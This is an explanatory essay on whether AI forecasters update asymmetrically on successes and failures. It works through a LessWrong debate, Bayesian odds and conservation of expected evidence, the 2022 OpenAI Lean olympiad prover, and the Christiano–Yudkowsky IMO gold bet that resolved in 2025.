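# Asymmetric updating on AI milestones: why failed attempts are read as progress or ignored

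## The claim that AI failures do not count

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often give a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date when AI will reach a given level of ability. A "shorter" timeline puts that date sooner. An update is a change in a person's probability for a claim after new evidence. Much of the evidence on AI is news about milestones, which are named achievements that observers use to judge progress. One example is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students.

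Some observers complain that people predict earlier dates for AI milestones when a system reaches one, but keep their forecasts the same or even move them earlier again when a system misses one. This fault is called asymmetric updating, which means responding more strongly to evidence in one direction than to equally strong evidence in the other.

### The exchange on LessWrong

A compact version of the complaint comes from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. In *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, posted there in January 2023, blaked (2023) described falling in love with a chatbot character. Readers argued in the comments over how capable such systems were. Two of them, writing as LGS and Veedrac, turned the argument into a set of predictions about GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. They refer to GPT-4 as already available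 in their remarks on timelines, so those remarks date from about that month.

The predictions concerned two puzzles that the older ChatGPT had got wrong. The first was to describe the shape of the wet streak that a melting ice cube leaves on sand as it swings from a string, and LGS expected GPT-4 to fail it. The second was to find the most points at which a circle and a triangle can cross (six), and LGS expected GPT-4 to solve it. LGS later reported that both predictions had come true and asked whether Veedrac was now moving towards longer timelines. Veedrac wanted more data first, and pointed out having offered to bet thinking that LGS expected GPT-4 to fail both puzzles. The results were therefore a disappointment under LGS's understanding of the bet and mixed under Veedrac's.

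LGS then argued more generally that people on LessWrong, though not necessarily Veedrac, tended to take the most excited or most alarmed view of AI abilities and never to say that a system had impressed them less than they expected. LGS had been looking for such a statement for some time and could not recall one.

Veedrac answered that a reasonable person should expect to shorten a timeline around releases and lengthen it around non-releases, meaning results or models that people expected by some date but that did not appear or that their makers withheld. Shortening a timeline repeatedly after a series of releases would then be reasonable. LGS accepted the principle but argued that it did not cover GPT-4. The model had arrived roughly when people expected, so they could learn little from the date and could only judge how good it was compared with expectations.

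LGS named three other cases in which people "ought to have updated towards longer timelines, but didn't": self-driving cars, which had not arrived when promised; AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II; and OpenAI's attempt to train a system to prove IMO problems in formal mathematics.

### Three claims in one complaint

The three cases do not illustrate the same mistake. LGS's comment contains at least three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

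LGS claimed that the OpenAI prover had simply failed, yet people read this as progress and "somehow" shortened their timelines. Confirming this would require forecasts made by the same person before and after the news, showing a shorter timeline, and a statement from beforehand of how well that person expected the system to do. The claim depends on that statement, which is the hard part to find. Solving a few problems would be good news to someone who expected the system to solve none, even though it fell short of its makers' goal, but bad news to someone who expected it to win a medal. The claim would hold in full only if someone who expected a medal shortened their timeline.

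With self-driving cars, the charge is that people ignore failures and silences, leaving their forecasts unchanged when they should have lengthened them. The evidence would be two dated forecasts from the same person, one made before the promised date and one after, with the second no longer than the first. The size of the expected change depends on how confident the person was. Someone who was nearly certain that driverless trucks would be on the roads by 2020 should have made a large revision in 2021, while someone who gave it a one in ten chance needed only a small one and might reasonably not have mentioned it. The lack of public announcements that LGS noticed is therefore weak evidence, since it concerns only what people post on a forum. People may have revised their forecasts privately, or never have held the forecast that failed.

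AlphaStar beat two professional players in December 2018. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) recounts that many observers soon objected that it had won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human. LGS claimed that people shortened their timelines at the first news and never moved back after the correction. Testing this requires forecasts from the same person before the success, after it, and after the correction. The last forecast should reverse only the part of the change that rested on the mistake, because a corrected result may still be a good one. A survey would also provide some evidence for the claim if, years later, people recalled the victory far more often than an equally well-publicised objection to it.

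Each of these three claims can be true or false independently of the others, so proving one does not settle the other two. A person who reads a failure as progress updates in the wrong direction, while one who ignores it updates too little. A person who forgets a setback may have updated correctly when the news came out.

### Priors, odds and likelihood ratios

All three claims depend on some standard for how much a person should have changed their view. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75 percent is odds of 3 to 1.

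Suppose that someone is waiting for a parcel. In the morning she thinks it 75 percent likely that the parcel will come today. This is her prior, the probability she holds before the new evidence. By noon nothing has come. Half of the deliveries on her street arrive after noon, so if the parcel is coming today, the chance of an empty doorstep at noon is one half. If the parcel is not coming today, an empty doorstep at noon is certain. The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false; here it is 0.5 divided by 1, or one half. The rule is

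new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and it takes her from 3 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 percent. The empty doorstep is negative evidence, an observation that lowers the probability of the hypothesis under discussion. She has learned something from a thing that did not happen, although she has learned only a modest amount, because parcels often come late in the day.

At one o'clock the courier's website changes to "out for delivery". Suppose this message is twice as common for parcels that arrive the same day as for those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so her odds go from 1.5 to 1 back to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The ratio of 2 cancels the earlier ratio of one half because they are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. This calculation assumes the message is just as informative whether or not the morning was empty.

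This equality can be hard to see in percentages. The same ratio of one half that takes her from 75 to 60 percent would take a person at 90 percent down to about 82, and a person at 50 percent down to about 33. The first drops by 8 points and the second by 17, though both saw the same evidence and neither made an error. So comparing how many points or years a forecast moved after good and bad news cannot reveal asymmetric updating unless one also knows where the forecast started.

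The likelihood ratio also explains why some failures should be nearly ignored. Several LessWrong commenters thought that the ice-cube puzzle had no clean answer. One argued for an ellipse, another argued for a point because the cube would stop swinging before much of it had melted, and LGS conceded that the question was bad. If a capable system would often give the "wrong" answer to a question, it is about as likely to fail as a weak one, so the ratio is close to 1 and a failure hardly changes the odds. The circle-and-triangle question is a better test because its answer is not in dispute. Even there, one commenter's first thought was three, and he predicted that most random adults would say the same, so a wrong answer would have distinguished a machine from an expert better than from an ordinary person.

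### One-sided movement and biased movement

LGS's argument relied on conservation of expected evidence, the principle that a person's present probability must equal the average of their possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. LGS paraphrased it as a rule that a person should be equally likely to update in either direction. Veedrac correctly objected that the balance holds only across all possible outcomes, so the updates a person actually makes need not be half up and half down.

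A forecaster can raise her probability several times in a row, and never lower it, without making a mistake. She might believe, for example, that AI will reach some milestone if and only if each of the next three models improves as expected, and give each model an 80 percent chance of doing so, whatever the others do. Her probability for the milestone begins at 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), then rises to 64 percent after the first success, 80 percent after the second and 100 percent after the third. A disappointing model at any stage would have lowered it to zero. At each step she expected a likely small rise and an unlikely large fall, which balance on average, and in just over half of all cases all three models succeed and she never has to lower her probability.

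Veedrac gave a similar account. Most of the updates that had shortened Veedrac's timeline since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, came from seeing an expected success arrive, which lowered the probability of slow progress.

Forecasts with a deadline drift the other way, falling with each year that the event doesn't happen. Someone who gives an event a 50 percent chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly over the years, should be at 33 percent if it hasn't happened after five years and at 9 percent if it hasn't happened after nine. Someone who saw only these revisions might accuse the forecaster of a bias towards pessimism, but would have as little reason to do so as LGS would have to accuse the forecaster with the three models of a bias towards hype.

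A poor starting forecast can also produce a run of updates in one direction. Veedrac suspected that many people had underrated language models until GPT-3 made them reconsider. Such people may weigh each new surprise properly and still keep updating the same way because that forecast was poor. After enough surprises, they should suspect this and revise further than the latest result alone would require, but this is a different failing from the one LGS described.

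Biased movement, by contrast, comes from weighing evidence wrongly. In the parcel example, suppose the woman gives full weight to the message on the website but too little to the empty doorstep, multiplying her odds by 0.8 when she should have multiplied them by 0.5. She ends the afternoon at 4.8 to 1, or about 83 percent, although the two pieces of evidence should have cancelled out. Her forecasts still went down and then up, so whether a record looks balanced or lopsided doesn't by itself show whether the updating was biased.

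One can tell them apart by checking forecasts against what later happened. A person who habitually discounts bad news about AI will tend, over many milestones, to predict dates that are too early. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, checked predictions that AI experts gave the researcher Katja Grace in 2016. The dates by which the experts thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The experts also gave wider ranges, meant to contain the true date nine times in ten, which missed for only one milestone, the video game *Angry Birds*, where they had expected AI to have beaten humans already.

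An even split counts against a strong lean towards optimism among those experts. It cannot rule out a moderate one, because there were only twelve milestones. A group with an independent 70 percent chance of being too early on each milestone would still be too early on six or fewer about 12 percent of the time. The count is also not direct evidence about updating, since the experts made these forecasts at a single date. Someone can start with a well-balanced forecast and then revise it badly, which only repeated forecasts from the same people would reveal.

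### What the commenters remembered

LGS had no such series of forecasts, so the charge rested on what LGS recalled reading and hearing. Others in the thread remembered things differently. LGS recalled it being "common knowledge" around 2015 and 2016 that truck drivers would be out of work within three to five years, and added that people often forget what they used to believe. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the computer scientists and technology workers he knew had been much more cautious. In 2016 he had put the chance of a self-driving ride service in about ten large American cities by mid-2023 at around 60 percent, and he had found few people more optimistic. Between 2016 and 2018 he made even-odds bets on the question, partly to create a record of people's views. LGS answered with a press report on the collapse in the market value of self-driving companies. That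 report supports LGS's memory of the earlier optimism, but it also suggests that investors, at least, lengthened their timelines.

Two participants did report moving toward later dates. Veedrac wrote that their most likely date for advanced AI had moved steadily later until recent results reversed the change. Christiano wrote in *self driving car bets* (2023) that the slow arrival of self-driving cars, together with a lifetime of seeing things take surprisingly long, had "tempered my AI timelines", though he still gave at least a 30 percent chance to "truly crazy stuff" within ten years. LGS had looked for written statements like these and found none. They disprove the claim that people never update this way, but they are too few to disprove the claim that people rarely do. Christiano also gives no figure for his earlier timeline, so readers can't tell whether he moved it as far as the evidence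 warranted.

Memory is especially poor evidence in this dispute, because part of LGS's complaint is that people remember successes longer than setbacks. If that is true, people's recollections of how they reacted to AI news, including LGS's own, are unreliable on this point. Better evidence comes from dated records, such as forecasts, bets and survey answers from before the result was known, and what people published in the days after an attempt failed.

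## The 2022 OpenAI olympiad prover and how it was received

LGS claims that the OpenAI prover failed, even though it received the problems in formal notation and had a brute-force algebra solver to help it, and that people shortened their timelines anyway. OpenAI published enough detail in February 2022 to check whether the prover failed. Checking whether people shortened their timelines depends on what they wrote in the days and weeks that followed.

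### How the prover worked

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user types a theorem in Lean's language and then proves it with commands called tactics. Each tactic turns the current goal into simpler goals, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Because Lean rejects any invalid step, researchers can let a machine guess freely and still trust the proofs Lean accepts.

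*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's prover, which used a language model with 774 million parameters trained on web pages, then on mathematical text, and finally on human proofs from mathlib, Lean's main library. For each goal, the model suggested eight tactics. Lean tried them, and a search program picked one of the resulting goals and ran the model on it, repeating this up to 512 times in one attempt. The search favoured goals that the model estimated had short proofs.

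The researchers then ran the system on a large set of theorems, added every proof that Lean accepted to the training data, and retrained the model. Eight rounds took about 2,000 days of computing on an A100, a data-centre chip. The set included about 25,000 theorems from mathlib, 5,600 inequalities generated by a program, and 327 exercises, mostly from contest textbooks, that the team translated into Lean by hand. They wanted problems of widely varying difficulty so that the model could learn from its proofs of easy ones how to prove harder ones. By the end, it had proved 100 of the 327 exercises.

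The generated inequalities allowed a clean test of the method, because the researchers could set how deeply each one nested simpler inequalities. At the deepest level, the models retrained on their own proofs proved six inequalities. When the team only searched for longer, without retraining, they proved none.

### What the score measured

OpenAI measured the result on miniF2F, a set of 488 mathematical statements that Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) compiled as a step towards the IMO. Only 40 come from the IMO itself. The rest come from two American school contests, the AMC and the AIME, and from ordinary school and university exercises. Most of the 488 are algebra or number theory, because geometry and combinatorics are harder to write in formal languages. When a contest problem requires students to find an answer, the formal version usually supplies the answer and requires only a proof that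 it is correct. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes much easier.

The benchmark has two halves of 244 statements each, one for validation and one for testing. Researchers usually consult the validation half while developing a system and keep the test half for the final measurement. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, the post that announced the work on 2 February 2022, gave as its headline result a score of 41.2 percent against a previous best of 29.3 percent, both on the validation half. The table shows these scores beside the test scores. Its figures come from Polu and colleagues, except those for the two older systems, which come from Zheng and colleagues.

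| System | Attempts per problem | Validation half | Test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of tactics, no neural network | 1 | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| Earlier OpenAI prover | 8 | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| New prover before the eight rounds | 8 | 35.5% | 31.1% |
| New prover after the eight rounds | 8 | 41.2% | 34.5% |

On the test half, the new prover solved roughly 13 more problems than the old one, a gain of about 5 percentage points, compared with the 12 suggested by the headline. About 8 of the 13 came from the eight rounds of retraining. The rest came from other changes, including a search that could try twice as many tactics per attempt. A program that worked through a fixed list of tactics, with no learning, solved a little over half as many test problems as the new prover.

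The benchmark also had faults. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared each formal statement with the same problem in ordinary language and found discrepancies in more than half. Some of the formal versions simplified the problem. The review came three years after OpenAI's announcement, so its count may not hold for the version OpenAI used, but the discrepancies are a reason not to treat a proved statement as a solved contest problem.

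### The two olympiad problems

The new prover solved two of the 40 IMO statements, and in both cases a mathlib tactic called nlinarith did most of the algebra. It proves inequalities by multiplying known facts together and looking for a combination of the results that gives the goal, but it often needs a hint. Zheng and colleagues give the example of proving that ab ≤ 1 when a² + b² = 2. A square is never negative, so (a − b)² ≥ 0, which expands to a² + b² − 2ab ≥ 0. Since a² + b² is 2, 2ab ≤ 2 and so ab ≤ 1. The tactic can handle the expansion and rearranging, but it failed on this problem without the hint to use (a − b)². An earlier OpenAI model had supplied that hint.

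The first IMO problem, from 1964, asks for a proof that the sides a, b and c of any triangle satisfy

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc

The model's entire proof was one call to nlinarith, with the hint that the squares of the differences between the sides are never negative. One can see why this is enough by subtracting the left side from the right, which leaves

½ [(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (b + c − a)(b − c)² + (c + a − b)(c − a)²]

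Any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, so the first factor in each product is positive. The squares cannot be negative, so the whole expression is at least zero. Polu and colleagues report that the tactic could not finish without the hint. The model listed four squares, one more than it needed, since (a − c)² and (c − a)² are equal.

The second problem, from 1961, gives three equations, x + y + z = a, x² + y² + z² = b² and xy = z². Students must solve them and find the conditions on a and b under which x, y and z are distinct positive numbers. The formal version states the conditions (a > 0 and b² < a² < 3b²) and requires only a proof that distinct positive solutions satisfy them. Polu and colleagues call this "a much weaker version" of the original. The first condition is immediate, and the others follow from expanding (x + y + z)² and noting that squares of differences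 between distinct numbers are positive. The third equation, xy = z², is not needed. The model split the goal into parts and used nlinarith three times, and only the last use required its hint.

How much credit the model deserves for such hints is debatable. An expert who knows about nlinarith might try the squares of the differences first, while a program without that habit faces a large search. One LessWrong reader estimated that a hint of about ten symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of 10 to 100 symbols, has between 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ possible forms, of which perhaps a dozen work. This probably overstates the difficulty, because most of those strings are not valid Lean and the useful ones follow a common pattern.

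### Whether it was a failed attempt

LGS was right about the algebra solver and nearly right that the system could not solve IMO problems. The project is harder to call a failure, because OpenAI was not trying to win a medal with it. The researchers wanted to know whether retraining the model on proofs it had found would work better than search alone, and whether it would raise the score on miniF2F. Retraining did both, though the score on the test half of miniF2F rose only modestly.

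OpenAI labelled the announcement a "Milestone" and called the results "extremely exciting". In the same post, it conceded that the system was "still very far from best-student performance" and solved hard olympiad problems only occasionally. It also said the work might encourage other researchers to pursue the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins gold when it receives the problems in formal language and answers with formal proofs. In the paper, Polu and colleagues said they thought the main limitation was that their models could not chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning, so long proofs were out of reach with the computing power they had. They also found that the success rate on mathlib theorems rose with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each further gain of the same size would need several times as many rounds.

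A reader in 2022 could therefore reasonably have moved either way, depending on what that reader had expected of the system.

### What readers wrote in February 2022

Michaël Trazzi summarised the work on LessWrong the same day, in *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*. The first commenter thought that the proofs relied mostly on Lean's tactics and that OpenAI was "trying too hard to convince me this is impressive", and would have been more impressed by a proof in combinatorics or number theory. Trazzi defended the prover's multi-step proofs but agreed that the result was not a huge breakthrough. He said he had learned that the task was still hard two years after OpenAI's first prover, but that such models could now prove a theorem that took several steps. This was a small positive update, and he attached no date to it.

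Another commenter, who had built a rival prover called Proverbot9001, objected that machine learning for formal proofs was not new and that other projects were further along at proving useful things. A third called the research very harmful and asked OpenAI to stop. That commenter plainly thought the work mattered but did not mention a date or a changed forecast, and someone can think research is dangerous without thinking it has just sped up. Others replied that a machine able to do mathematics might help make AI safe.

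The most alarmed forecast in the thread was about AlphaCode, DeepMind's program for competitive programming, which came out at the same time, rather than the olympiad prover. A programmer wrote that he was "mostly concerned about the other development", called it a "fire alarm for general AI" and expected AI to overtake the best programmers within a few years. Another reader answered, "Just like the push to automate truck drivers. Any day now." LGS was writing about a year later, and anyone who recalls people shortening their timelines that month could easily be recalling their reaction to AlphaCode.

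The people who knew Lean best responded more warmly, but they were not discussing timelines. In *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, a thread on the Lean community's chat site, Bailey (2022) called the news "very exciting", and several others congratulated the team. Bailey had also noticed a typo in one of the displayed proofs. The problem involves two functions, f(x) = Ax + B and g(x) = Bx + A, where A and B differ, but the Lean version gave both formulas to f. At x = 0, the value the model's proof used, f would have to equal both B and A, which is impossible, and anything can be proved from impossible assumptions.

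OpenAI had presented this proof as evidence that its models could chain several non-trivial steps. Stanislas Polu, the paper's lead author, acknowledged in the thread that the error made the problem trivial and added a footnote to the post within hours. The problem came from the training exercises, so the error did not affect the benchmark score, but it weakened the example that best answered the sceptics. The rest of the thread was technical, including a discussion of whether the final model could reliably reprove theorems that an earlier one had proved. Polu said that some hard theorems might be proved only once during the whole process.

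Paul Christiano's forecasts from before and after the news are better evidence than any of these comments. In November 2021, during an exchange with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that led to a bet between them, he first put the chance of an AI winning IMO gold by the end of 2025 below 4 percent, then raised it to 8. He made this change before OpenAI's announcement, and he explained on Trazzi's post that he did so mainly because he had learned how the contest works. He had looked up past problems and medal thresholds and found that solving four of the six problems was sometimes enough for gold, and that a contestant could often get there by answering only easy questions.

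Christiano wrote *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) "in honor of" OpenAI's result, giving both men a last chance to adjust their forecasts. He kept his at 8 percent and said that he did not plan to revise it further. He added that he would not be surprised by a silver or bronze medal, so a system solving a few of the easier problems was probably within what he already expected. He is one person, but he is the only participant with a dated forecast from both before and after the announcement.

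Some commenters on that post were more confident. One gave gold a 30 percent chance, on the intuition that results so far were "the thin edge of a wedge". That commenter may well have taken the prover as a sign of faster progress, but gave no earlier figure for comparison. Another, an IMO silver medalist who had served on the jury of a similar contest, cited AlphaCode as the reason for giving AI a more than 50 percent chance of being able to solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024. Someone also opened a market on the question at Manifold, a prediction site, where one trader pushed the probability of gold down from 58 to 40 percent. The market opened too late to show what its users had thought before the announcement.

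A larger group of forecasters was already making predictions on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. Metaculus's *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International Math Olympiad?* (2021) had been open since March 2021, so its history could in principle show whether the crowd's forecast moved. Trazzi's post records that, at the time of the announcement, the users' combined forecast was 26 December 2032 and a differently weighted version gave 3 April 2035. No matching figure from January 2022, or from later that February, appears to have survived in public, so these dates don't show whether the forecast moved earlier, later or not at all.

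An October 2024 copy of the Metaculus question shows a median of July 2026. Forecasters had brought their date forward by more than six years, but in that time they had also seen GPT-4 and DeepMind's silver-medal score in July 2024, so the change does not show how they reacted to OpenAI's prover.

Few commenters in these threads gave numbers, and other people may have done what LGS described without writing it down. But the written reactions included much of the scepticism that LGS thought was missing, and no commenter reported both disappointment with the prover and a shorter timeline.

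### Gold-level scores in 2025

In July 2025, less than three and a half years after the prover, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that former IMO medallists had graded the model's solutions, which scored 35 points out of 42. OpenAI announced the result before it had been independently confirmed. Google DeepMind also reached gold level and, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, waited until the following Monday to say so. OpenAI's model solved the third problem, and Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes that the third and sixth problems are sometimes very hard even for professional mathematicians.

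The outcome shows that forecasts of a gold-level score in the 2030s were too late, but not whether the 2022 result should have moved those forecasts earlier or later. It therefore doesn't settle whether people who saw the 2022 prover as progress were right and LGS was wrong.

In the earlier example, the empty doorstep at noon was negative evidence even if the parcel arrives at four o'clock. The same reasoning applies to a prover. Suppose that in January 2022 a forecaster gave gold by the end of 2025 a 10 percent chance. She thought a result as limited as OpenAI's in February 2022 had a one in three chance of appearing if gold was coming by that deadline, and a one in two chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is two thirds, so her odds should fall from 1:9 to 2:27, or about 7 percent. If her estimates are sound, gold will still arrive in about 7 of every 100 such cases, and she will have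 been right to lower her forecast in those cases too.

Another forecaster could have had good reasons to reverse those two chances and raise the forecast instead. Judging which of them was right requires looking at what people knew in 2022 about how such research usually develops, because the date an AI reached gold is not enough to settle it.

The two OpenAI systems also worked differently. The 2022 prover needed problems written in Lean and relied on Lean's tactics. According to Alexander Wei's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the 2025 model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools or internet access. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers attributed the result to general-purpose training methods and to letting the model compute for hours, with very little work specific to the IMO. OpenAI could have reached gold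 this way even if the 2022 approach had been a dead end.

The two systems have some continuity, since both improved by training on their own attempts. DeepMind's 2024 silver-medal system, which combined a language model with search, was closer still to the 2022 design. Someone who judged in 2022 that this family of methods would keep improving could have made a sound argument for a shorter timeline from the results on the generated inequalities.

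## How far a failure should move a forecast

Before anyone makes an attempt, a forecaster can work out how far its failure should lower her probability for a claim. She needs three numbers: her current probability for the claim, her probability that the attempt will succeed, and the probability she would give the claim if the attempt succeeded. By conservation of expected evidence, these determine what her probability for the claim should be after a failure.

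### Why the two updates must balance

Call the claim H and the success E. H might be "AI will transform the economy by 2040", and E might be "an AI wins IMO gold by 2025". P(H | E) means the probability of H if E happens. Since E either happens or doesn't, the law of total probability divides P(H) into two parts:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is what the forecaster believes now, and the right side is the weighted average of what she might believe later, so this equation is the rule. LessWrong users call it conservation of expected evidence, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky coined. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* lists two other names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

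Rearranging the terms gives a form that is easier to use:

fall after failure = rise after success × (chance of success ÷ chance of failure)

If an attempt has a one in ten chance of success, failure should move the forecast one ninth as far as success would. If the chance is nine in ten, failure should move it nine times as far as success would. The two changes should be equal only when success and failure are equally likely. It is fair to compare the changes in percentage points because both start from the same probability.

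A forecaster who didn't expect a success may be right to barely react to a failure, but one who did expect it should react strongly. Paul Christiano gave a self-driving ride service a 60 percent chance of arriving by mid-2023. Those are odds of 3 to 2, so its absence should have shifted his views one and a half times as far as its arrival would have, in the opposite direction.

The rule also means that a forecaster can't raise her probability both after a success and after a failure. If success would raise it, failure has to lower it, because her current probability is a weighted average of the two updated probabilities and can't be smaller than both.

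Conservation applies to probabilities and average dates, but not to the median date that forecasters usually quote, by which they think AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40 percent chance of arriving in 2050. Her median is 2030. If she then learns which date is right, her median will either stay at 2030 or move to 2050, so it can only move later. Her average date is 2038, and its expected change is zero because it has a 60 percent chance of moving 8 years earlier and a 40 percent chance of moving 12 years later. A series of medians that all move in the same direction is therefore poor evidence of bias.

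### Christiano's advance statement

Christiano published all three numbers in February 2022. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he kept his forecast of IMO gold by 2025 at 8 percent and added that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) He didn't work out what he should conclude if no gold came, but his figures determine it:

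(0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.237

Success would have raised his forecast by 15 points, and failure should have lowered it by only 1.3. He also expected a gold to raise his probability of a hard takeoff (a sudden jump from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it) from 30 to 50 percent. By the same calculation, failure to win gold should have lowered that probability to about 28 percent.

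Even this small fall would have been gradual. If he had spread the 8 percent evenly over the four contests from 2022 to 2025, each summer without a gold would have lowered his 2040 forecast by about a third of a percentage point. Few people would notice a change of that size in their own views, let alone post about it. An observer would have seen either a large jump towards earlier dates after a gold or no apparent change after a failure, and both would have been correct updates.

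Small changes add up when there are many of them. Christiano's figures imply that he thought gold was twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 (12.8 percent) as if it wasn't (6.4 percent). A gold therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a failure has one of about 0.93. Suppose a forecaster starts at 25 percent and follows ten milestones like this one. The table shows what her final forecast should be, and what it would be if she counted successes but dismissed each failure as too small to matter.

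| Results | Counting everything | Counting only successes |
|---|---|---|
| One success, nine failures | 26% | 40% |
| Ten failures | 14% | 25% |

LGS's complaint could therefore be true of someone's forecasts over several years even if they had good reason to say nothing about each failure. The calculation assumes that the ten results are independent once we know whether transformative AI is coming. If current models fail ten mathematics tests because they can't write long proofs, those failures should count for much less than ten failures in unrelated fields.

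Christiano also guessed in advance that there was a 20 percent chance of a bronze or silver, and said that neither would change these forecasts. The whole drop should therefore come in the remaining 72 percent of cases, where no AI wins a medal, and his 2040 figure there should be 23.3 percent. By this standard, he would have been consistent if he had left his forecasts unchanged after a silver medal with no gold after it.

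### Scoring and settling the bet

Yudkowsky had put the chance of gold at 16 percent or more, and Christiano treated this as exactly 16. He proposed to score the two forecasts by how much probability each man had given to what actually happened, with one bit of credit for each factor of two:

credit to Yudkowsky if gold came = log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit

credit to Christiano if it did not = log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about one eighth of a bit

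These uneven rewards are fair, because each man could expect to gain a little by his own probabilities, about 0.04 bits for Christiano and 0.05 for Yudkowsky. But correctly predicting that an unlikely thing won't happen earns very little each time, and Christiano would have needed about eight such wins to make up for one loss. He told a commenter that he would have preferred a question on which his own forecast was closer to 50–50. Observers would also have learned more from a "no" on such a question.

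Christiano first wrote that someone who trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold, and otherwise give Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky. A reader thought this far too strong for a question neither man had studied much, and suggested factors of about 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He noted that the bet compared what each of them had come up with in a few hours, which is imperfect evidence about whose general view of AI is right.

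Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano set out his conditions for conceding in a comment on Manifold's market for the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to be built before 15 July 2025. It had to solve enough of that year's problems for gold, with no partial credit, in the 4.5 hours contestants get each day. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

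OpenAI and Google announced gold-level scores that month. The market was to resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A commenter on Christiano's original post later reported that it had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", so Yudkowsky earned his one bit.

This does not show whether Christiano raised his 2040 forecast to 40 percent. He had seen more than three years of other AI news since 2022, and before the contest he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so much of any change could have come before the gold. Traders on the Manifold market gave gold a 45 percent chance shortly before the contest. A reader who accepted that figure, along with Christiano's forecasts of 40 percent after a gold and 23.7 percent without one, should already have had a 2040 forecast of 31 percent before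 the result. The gold would then have added only 9 points. Looking only at what people wrote in the week of an announcement misses any changes they made to their forecasts earlier.

Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of these contests. He defined the hardest in advance as problem 6, with two exceptions. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024, AlphaProof, part of DeepMind's silver-medal system, solved problem 6 (Epoch AI, 2025). But that year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the hardest by Christiano's definition was problem 3, which AlphaProof failed. In 2025 the hardest was problem 6, and neither OpenAI's model nor Google's solved it.

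Yudkowsky had given no probability for this question, so the failure did not show Christiano to be the better forecaster. Because Christiano had thought failure 96 percent likely, it should hardly have changed his other forecasts. Even someone who weighed both correctly should have reacted more to the gold medal than to the unsolved problem.

### When a missed goal is good news

If an attempt has only two possible outcomes and success would raise a probability, failure must lower it. Most attempts have more than two possible outcomes, and a result can miss the goal and still be evidence that the goal is near.

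Suppose Anna and Ben each give a 20 percent chance to an AI winning IMO gold within four years. A company is about to test a new prover that it hopes will solve most olympiad problems (strong success), but the prover may solve only a few (partial success) or none. Anna and Ben have different expectations of the test, as the first two columns of figures show.

| Observer and result | Chance if gold is coming | Chance if it is not | New probability of gold |
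|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: strong success | 10% | 1% | 71% |
| Anna: partial success | 60% | 29% | 34% |
| Anna: no success | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Ben: strong success | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| Ben: partial success | 40% | 55% | 15% |
| Ben: no success | 10% | 40% | 6% |

The prover solves a few problems. Anna thought this result was about twice as likely if gold was four years or less away as if it wasn't (60 percent against 29). Her odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.52, and her probability from 20 to 34 percent. Ben expected a prover that close to gold to do better, and gave this result a 40 percent chance if gold was that close and 55 percent if it wasn't. His likelihood ratio is about 0.73, and his probability falls to 15 percent.

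Anna and Ben both obey conservation of expected evidence. Before the test, Anna gave the three results chances of about 3, 35 and 62 percent, and Ben gave them 14, 52 and 34. Each observer's three possible new probabilities, weighted by those chances, average 20 percent.

Anna and Ben would have reacted the same way to a strong success, so their disagreement shows only when the result falls short. A critic who saw Anna shorten her timeline after the company missed its goal might take this as proof of LGS's first claim, that people read failures as progress. The criticism would be fair only if she had held Ben's expectations before the test and reasoned from her own afterwards.

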